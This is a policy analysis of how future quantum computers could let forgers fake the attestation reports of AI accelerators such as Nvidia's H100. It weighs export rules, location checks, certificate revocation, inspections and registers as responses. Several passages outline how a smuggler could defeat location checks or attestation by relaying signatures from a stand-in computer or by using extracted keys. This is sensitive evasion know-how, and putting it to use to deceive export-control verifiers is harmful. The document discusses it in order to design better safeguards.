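An early machine would also have a queue. At four months a key, IonQ's design could break about three P-384 keys a year, and an intelligence service might have better uses for it than a GPU vendor's CA. A state that wanted to cheat on an agreement about computing power would probably find time for the CA key, and it would need only that one, because breaking it makes every chip under the CA forgeable at once. If the vendor has by then moved its CA to a post-quantum algorithm, the forger has to break the key of every chip it wants to forge. On a Google-style machine, breaking 10,000 device keys one at a time would take 500 to 630 days, compared with about an hour and a half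 for the CA key. Solving keys in batches is faster. Babbush and colleagues note that a 2023 design needs about 200 million gates for a single key but only 50 million per key when it solves many together. Attestation would then become unreliable gradually, over months or years.

A certificate's expiry date does not indicate when attestation stops being reliable, because a certificate valid until 9999 becomes forgeable on the same day as one that expires next spring.

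The date also depends on how much risk the verifier can accept. Suppose she believes there is a 10% chance of a break by 2029, 30% by 2032 and 55% by 2035. (These numbers are invented, and more pessimistic than the 2024 survey.) A cloud customer with moderately sensitive data might tolerate a one-in-three chance and rely on attestation until 2032. The parties to a treaty might tolerate only a one-in-twenty chance and stop before 2029. Attestation therefore expires when the chance that a particular attacker can forge a report becomes too high for a particular verifier, even if nothing visible happens to the chips.

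There may be a public warning before quantum computers can break attestation keys. Pappalardo and colleagues propose, as a milestone for quantum computers, breaking an old 512-bit form of Diffie-Hellman that ordinary computers can already break. They estimate that this would take 21 minutes and 6,656 cat qubits, less than a quarter of the qubits needed to break a key on a 256-bit elliptic curve. A company that reached this milestone would certainly announce it, and verifiers could treat the announcement as a signal to stop relying on old keys, but a secret programme would give no such warning.

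### Whether the old chips will retire in time

The optimistic case rests partly on how small today's quantum computers are. Going from about 100 qubits to 20,000 high-quality ones, let alone half a million, is a huge engineering task, and companies' roadmaps are promises to investors. The headline estimates are for a curve that is easier to break than the one in Nvidia's chips, and the lowest estimates depend on hardware that nobody has demonstrated, such as cat qubits that go 17 years without a bit-flip. If the break comes after 2035 and owners replace their GPUs quickly to save electricity, only a few percent of today's chips will still be in use, and most of those will be too old to matter for the largest training runs.

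In the pessimistic case, vendors keep selling chips with keys that a quantum computer could break. Blackwell has a 384-bit elliptic-curve identity key, Rubin probably does too, and each year's shipments are larger than the last. In Mosca's terms, y has not started to shrink, because no vendor has announced an accelerator with a post-quantum identity key. Meanwhile, nearly every new paper has lowered the estimate of how large a quantum computer the attack requires. The large cloud companies will replace their chips first, and the remaining chips will be with second owners and in countries that can't easily buy new ones, which is where a regulator most needs attestation.

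For a break in 2032 or earlier, the pessimists have the better argument, because about a third of the chips in the table would still be running in 2032 even with a short service life. For a break in 2035, the public evidence is inconclusive, because no generation of accelerators has yet aged under demand like today's.

A forger with a CA's private key doesn't need a surviving chip. The forger can impersonate a chip that was destroyed in 2031, or one that never existed, for as long as verifiers accept certificates under the old root. Both sides tend to count surviving chips, but that number doesn't limit forgery. Even if only 3% of the old chips are left in 2035, a verifier that accepts them must also accept every forged response in their name. Retiring the old chips therefore solves the problem only when verifiers stop trusting the old root, and anyone who still owns a working H100 will have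 a reason to object.

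## Governance options for chips whose attestation can be forged

Refusing every certificate under a vendor's old root would stop forgers, but it would also reject every working H100 that never enrolled a post-quantum key. Governments can instead push owners to enrol their chips in time, inspect the chips in person, or rely on evidence that doesn't come from the chips.

Three kinds of proposal would use attestation from chips already sold. Location checks would show whether an exported chip is still in the country that bought it. For training-run reports, chips would sign records of how much computing they did and on which model, so that a regulator could check a developer's declaration. Under an agreement between states to limit AI computing, each side would read reports from the other's data centres. In that case, the chips' operator would be a government, possibly one with its own quantum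 computer.

### Where location checks stand in December 2026

Location checks are the closest to becoming law. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a nonce and gets the signed answer t milliseconds later, the signal has travelled both ways, so

distance ≤ 100 km × t

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, needs at least 26 milliseconds. The operator can only add to this delay. Uncertainty about how long the chip takes to sign makes the distance estimate less precise, by 1,000 km for every 10 milliseconds.

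Verifying a chip's location by measuring its distance works only if the chip itself responds to the verifier. An owner who has computed the chip's private key can ship the GPU to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to sign responses with that key, so the verifier measures the distance to that computer instead of the GPU.

The US Chip Security Act, which Congress has not passed, would require location checks, or a substitute for them, on exported AI chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December lawmakers were circulating revised text from this bill and three others for inclusion in the annual defence bill, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. The head of an advocacy group quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*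 (2026) puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%.

A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes it at length. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An H100 that changes hands inside Malaysia in 2029 would therefore seem to need one, even if its first owner bought it years before the law. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic on-site audits count. The techniques must be feasible on the day the act becomes law, but the quoted passages don't require them to keep working for the life of the chip.

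Nvidia's own software is further along. In December 2025 the company launched Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it described as optional. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were Hoppers, that would be 2.5% of the Hopper chips Nvidia has sold outside China. The tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

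The operator installs the tool's agent on the host computer. Once a day, or on demand, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia for checking. But Nvidia supports this attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100 sends its telemetry without attestation, through a host computer that the operator controls, so the operator could fake the telemetry without a quantum computer.

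The one rule already in force doesn't depend on attestation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre they know provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 chips, or 95 eight-GPU servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers.

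BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If a foreign data centre later starts to serve restricted customers above the limit, chips it installed earlier can need a new authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). US rules for installed chips therefore currently rely on records and authorisations.

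### Enrolment as a condition of sale or support

In early enrolment, a chip uses its old key to sign a new post-quantum key before anyone can forge the old key's signatures, which keeps attestation useful after the break date. This works only on chips with a suitable fused secret, and Nvidia hasn't shown that the H100 has one. Where it works, it gives the strongest assurance of any option here and requires little more from the owner than a firmware update and a restart.

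Vendors can give owners a reason to enrol by making enrolment a condition of something the owners want. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers there must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install Fleet Intelligence "by all means" if that got its customers approved for GPUs. Such a condition works on any owner who needs more chips.

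Withdrawing support from chips that miss the enrolment deadline doesn't deter smugglers, who have no support contract to lose. It may also hurt someone who bought 200 used H100s in good faith and never heard of the deadline. Vendors can avoid much of that harm by enrolling any chip for free, whoever owns it, and by making enrolment the default in ordinary firmware updates.

Governments could write the same condition into export licences. BIS could once have also attached it to the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which approved particular data centres in advance. The November rule abolished that authorisation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

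### A post-quantum security chip on the board

A new external root of trust, a separate security chip on the board, could sign reports with its own post-quantum key. Its reports would show that the security chip is present and which firmware it let through to the GPU, but not which GPU it is attached to, because only solder connects the two. A smuggler could take the security chip off the board, leave it in Singapore to answer location checks, and ship the GPU elsewhere.

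The part is useful to a company that wants to keep outsiders from installing forged firmware on its own servers, since that company has no reason to cheat in this way. Installing the part is the main expense. Suppose it costs $10, and soldering it onto finished boards ruins one GPU in a hundred. For 8,000 GPUs, the parts would cost $80,000 and the ruined GPUs $2 million, at the average Hopper price of $25,000. The owner would pay for both, which is a good argument for waiting until the next board design.

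### Revoking the old certificate authority

Revocation requires no hardware changes. Once a vendor revokes its old certificate authority (CA) and signs the revocation with a post-quantum key, verifiers that check for revocation reject every report that relies on that CA, including forgeries they could not otherwise detect.

A report from an honest H100 that never enrolled looks the same as a forged one, because both have valid signatures from the right key and nothing in either report shows whether a chip or a laptop signed it. A rule based only on the report therefore has to accept both or reject both.

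Suppose two million Hopper GPUs are still running in 2032, their owners have enrolled 60% of them, and one operator is faking 4,000 chips. Revoking the old CA would stop the 4,000 fakes but also shut out the 800,000 genuine chips that have not been enrolled, or 200 for each fake. If verifiers keep trusting the old CA, other operators can fake any number of chips.

An excluded chip computes as well as before, but its owner loses customers who insist on attestation, and perhaps an export permission that depends on it. Exclusion doesn't affect smugglers who never attested. The large cloud companies will mostly have enrolled or replaced their chips before the exclusion takes effect, so the owners who lose business or permissions will tend to be universities, small clouds, and buyers in countries that can't get newer chips.

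Choosing when to revoke is also difficult. Revoking early shuts users out before the threat has arrived, but waiting for proof may leave forged reports in circulation for years, because the first attacker will probably keep quiet. Nvidia would have mixed motives, since revocation angers existing customers but also sells them replacements. Verifiers may not realise how much they depend on Nvidia's judgement. Even the version of Intel's GPU checks that runs locally gets its reference values and revocation status from Nvidia.

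Before revoking a CA whose signatures can be forged, a vendor can use a post-quantum CA to re-sign the device public keys in its factory records. Honest chips can then still pass attestation after the revocation. This is a stopgap that works only while computing each device's private key with a quantum computer remains slow.

The second way is to suspend the CA, which Nvidia could do at the first credible sign of a break. Under the internet's certificate standard, a suspension, or "hold", is the only kind of revocation the issuer can undo, and Nvidia's verification software returns a separate warning for it. A bank might accept reports with that warning for a few months while its suppliers enrol, but a treaty inspector would not.

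### How vendors dealt with leaked attestation keys

Attestation keys have leaked before, and the vendors' responses depended mostly on what the chip's designers had prepared.

Intel had prepared the most. In January 2018, researchers warned the company of a flaw that exposed the attestation keys of SGX, its older system for isolating programs. Intel made the flaw public that August. Because its processors derive attestation keys from a fused secret and the firmware version, updated processors could get new keys, and Intel's attestation service labelled those without the update out of date. The response to a related flaw in 2020 went less smoothly. Intel disclosed it in January but did not release the firmware fix until June, and in the meantime researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines. Both repairs took months, and Intel replaced keys instead of shutting anyone out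 permanently.

In 2019 researchers obtained identity keys from AMD's first generation of EPYC server processors. AMD had already corrected the firmware, but the chips still accepted the older, faulty release, so the researchers concluded that no software fix was possible. AMD solved the problem in a later generation, launched in 2021, by making attestation keys depend on the firmware version. This did not help owners of the older processors, whose attestation still offered little protection against a dishonest operator.

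In October 2025, researchers with physical access to current, fully updated servers obtained attestation keys from Intel's processors. They used the keys to make GPU work appear protected by Nvidia's confidential computing when it wasn't. On AMD's processors, they obtained the signing keys of software running in a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation keys. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to defend against physical attacks.

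Nvidia does not appear to have publicly carried out a mass revocation of GPU identity keys. Its software has fields for revocation, but customers have never seen how quickly the company would act, or whether it would revoke keys for chips they had paid for. A firmware update can't give the H100 a new identity key, so it seems closer to AMD's first EPYC processors than to Intel's processors. Intel's repairs also required processors to distinguish Intel's updates from forged ones, which chips that rely on elliptic-curve or RSA checks can't do after the break date.

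### Retirement and buy-back

A government or vendor could pay owners to hand in old chips. If half of the four million Hopper GPUs are still running, buying them back at $5,000 each would cost $10 billion. The $5,000 price is an assumption, and a low one while demand for the chips stays high. By comparison, the White House estimated that moving all civilian federal computers to post-quantum cryptography would cost $7.1 billion.

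Buying back and destroying these chips would reduce the computing power in unknown hands, but forgers could still impersonate the destroyed chips unless verifiers stopped accepting their identities. Owners would turn in broken chips first, and those with something to hide would not take part, although a smuggler might if the price were high enough. A trade-in discount on new, enrolled chips would shift the cost from taxpayers to the vendor, who would also gain a sale.

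Compulsory retirement puts the cost on owners. A government can order it domestically and defend the order in court, but has little power over chips already owned abroad. It can, however, refuse permission for the next transfer.

### Inspections and seals

An inspector who can touch the hardware doesn't need the chip's signature. She counts the GPUs, compares serial numbers, and puts tamper-evident seals on the boards so she can see at the next visit whether anyone has swapped a part. She can check a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator has sold 4,000 of 10,000 chips, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all present is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If he has sold only 100, she needs a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of finding a gap. At ten minutes a chip, that takes 50 hours, or about three days for two people.

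Visits should come at short notice so that the operator has no time to prepare. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the Chip Security Act because a scheduled visit lets operators move incriminating equipment beforehand. Advance notice also lets them borrow chips from another site to fill a gap, so if an owner has several data centres, inspectors should visit all of them on the same day.

Nvidia already inspects some sites after shipment, but private inspectors have limited powers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that a customer called Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put it on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any chips. A sales ban hurts a company that wants more chips, but it doesn't recover any the company may have moved.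 TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties for the checks it announced in November.

Honest operators bear most of the burden, since they have to let strangers into rooms with their customers' equipment. States can simply refuse entry.

### Registers built from supply records

A register would list every chip's serial number, a hash of its public key, and its last known owner and site. At 100 bytes per entry, a register of four million chips would take up 400 MB. A verifier using it would catch claims about chips that don't exist, but not a forger who computes a listed chip's private key and answers attestation requests in its place.

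Accurate records are difficult to compile. Huang told the Senate that smuggled chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer", a buyer that Nvidia's sales records don't cover. Licence files are also unreliable for this purpose. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026 but that none had shipped, so a register copied from those files would have wrongly counted all of them as delivered.

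Better sources for the register are the factory, which knows every public key, and the server makers, which know which chips went into which machine. Brokers would have to report resales, but dishonest ones would ignore the requirement. Whoever keeps the register should also publish a time-stamped hash of it well before the break date.

### Less weight for attestation

A verifier can also keep reading reports from old chips and believe them less. Say she thinks there is a chance p that the operator is cheating, and that a cheat's report passes with probability f while an honest one always passes. After a pass,

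chance of cheating = p·f / (p·f + 1 − p)

With p = 10% and f = 1%, a pass lowers her suspicion to about 0.1%. Once the operator can forge attestations at will, f rises to 100% and a pass leaves her suspicion at 10%.

Other evidence, such as electricity bills, can then be more informative. Ten thousand H100s at full load, with cooling and the rest of the server, draw about 14 megawatts, and 6,000 draw 8.4. If an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator has sold 4,000 chips, and that an operator who had done so would have a one-in-five chance of showing convincing bills, then bills that look right lower her estimate to about 2%. The operator could hide the sale by using the missing 5.6 megawatts to run heaters, for roughly $4 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is affordable next to the $100 million that the chips cost new, so the inspector would also want delivery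 records, network traffic and staff interviews.

The evidence has to be independent, so telemetry from an agent on the operator's own host adds little to an attestation report that passed through the same host. This approach is slower and leads to more mistakes, and a regulator will find it harder to defend a judgement of likelihood in court than a failed signature.

### Three cases compared

The table assumes that somebody can already forge the old signatures. Enrolment, and most of the register, would have to happen before then.

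| Option | Domestic cloud | Exported cluster | Rival state's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enrolment | Strong where the chip has the secret; owners have a reason to comply | Good for chips enrolled at sale, poor for old ones that change hands | Helps, but the state may refuse the vendor's firmware or attack chips in a laboratory |
| Post-quantum security chip | Useful against outsiders | Weak without seals | Weak without seals, and both sides must trust the part |
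| Revoking the old CA | Good once most owners have enrolled | Stops forged reports, hits second owners hardest | Each side will want to decide this for itself |
| Retirement or buy-back | Mostly pays for what owners would do anyway | Reaches willing sellers | Works as witnessed destruction, if the agreement provides for it |
| Inspection with seals | Auditors can do it if a dispute arises | The best check that chips are there, given short notice | The main check, if the state admits inspectors |
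| Supply register | Easy to build and to enforce | Good up to the first resale | Depends on each side's declaration and omits smuggled chips |
| Less weight for attestation | Only for chips that missed enrolment | For all unenrolled chips, probably years before a public break | From the first day of the agreement |

For a domestic cloud, enrolment, a register and an announced revocation date are probably enough, since customers can sue a provider who lies. An exported cluster also needs sample inspections. Between rival states, inspectors have to do most of the verification, and attestation mainly helps them decide where to look first.

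### Objections

**Vendors don't want controls in their chips.** In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim of infeasibility has since become less convincing. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

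The first objection is fair against a remote off switch, but enrolment only replaces a signing key, and the chip runs whether or not anyone trusts its signature. If the driver refused to work with unenrolled chips, Nvidia would have built the kill switch it objected to. Compliance costs are a better objection. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the act could bring new compliance costs for Nvidia, and Rudometkin worries about "vilifying an entire region" where his customers have already passed their background checks.

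**China won't accept keys that an American company controls.** In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20. China has reason to object, because Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the correct firmware hashes and decides what to revoke. An agreement between states would need roots of trust that both sides can examine, and it would have to cover Chinese accelerators, which Nvidia's certificates don't. The United States can still set conditions for chips it exports, because a buyer who dislikes them can decline to buy. Inspection with seals is probably easier to agree on, since neither side has to trust the other's cryptography.

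The key extractions of 2019 and 2025 support the view that attestation was never strong enough against an operator who owns the hardware. That view is largely right for a state with a good laboratory, even before anyone builds a quantum computer, but attestation still has value against ordinary smugglers. Where verifiers accept any genuine chip without checking which one it is, an operator can use one extracted key to attest for a whole data centre. A register of individual chips removes much of that advantage, because each stolen key then stands for only one chip, and a smuggler hiding 4,000 GPUs would have to extract 4,000 keys by hand. A quantum computer would make that manual work unnecessary, so after the break date attestation would lose its value against ordinary smugglers too.

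Regulators can count on newer chips replacing the old ones only once a generation ships with post-quantum identity keys. Blackwell has an elliptic-curve identity key, and Rubin probably does too, so replacing a Hopper with either one moves the problem to a faster chip. A regulator starting from nothing in 2027 might still reasonably leave H100s to inspectors and registers, and spend its effort on the chips that will make up most computing power in the 2030s. Nvidia's own service gives this approach some support, because Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest Hopper at all. Until chips with post-quantum identity keys ship, export licences could at least require that new chips leave the factory already enrolled.
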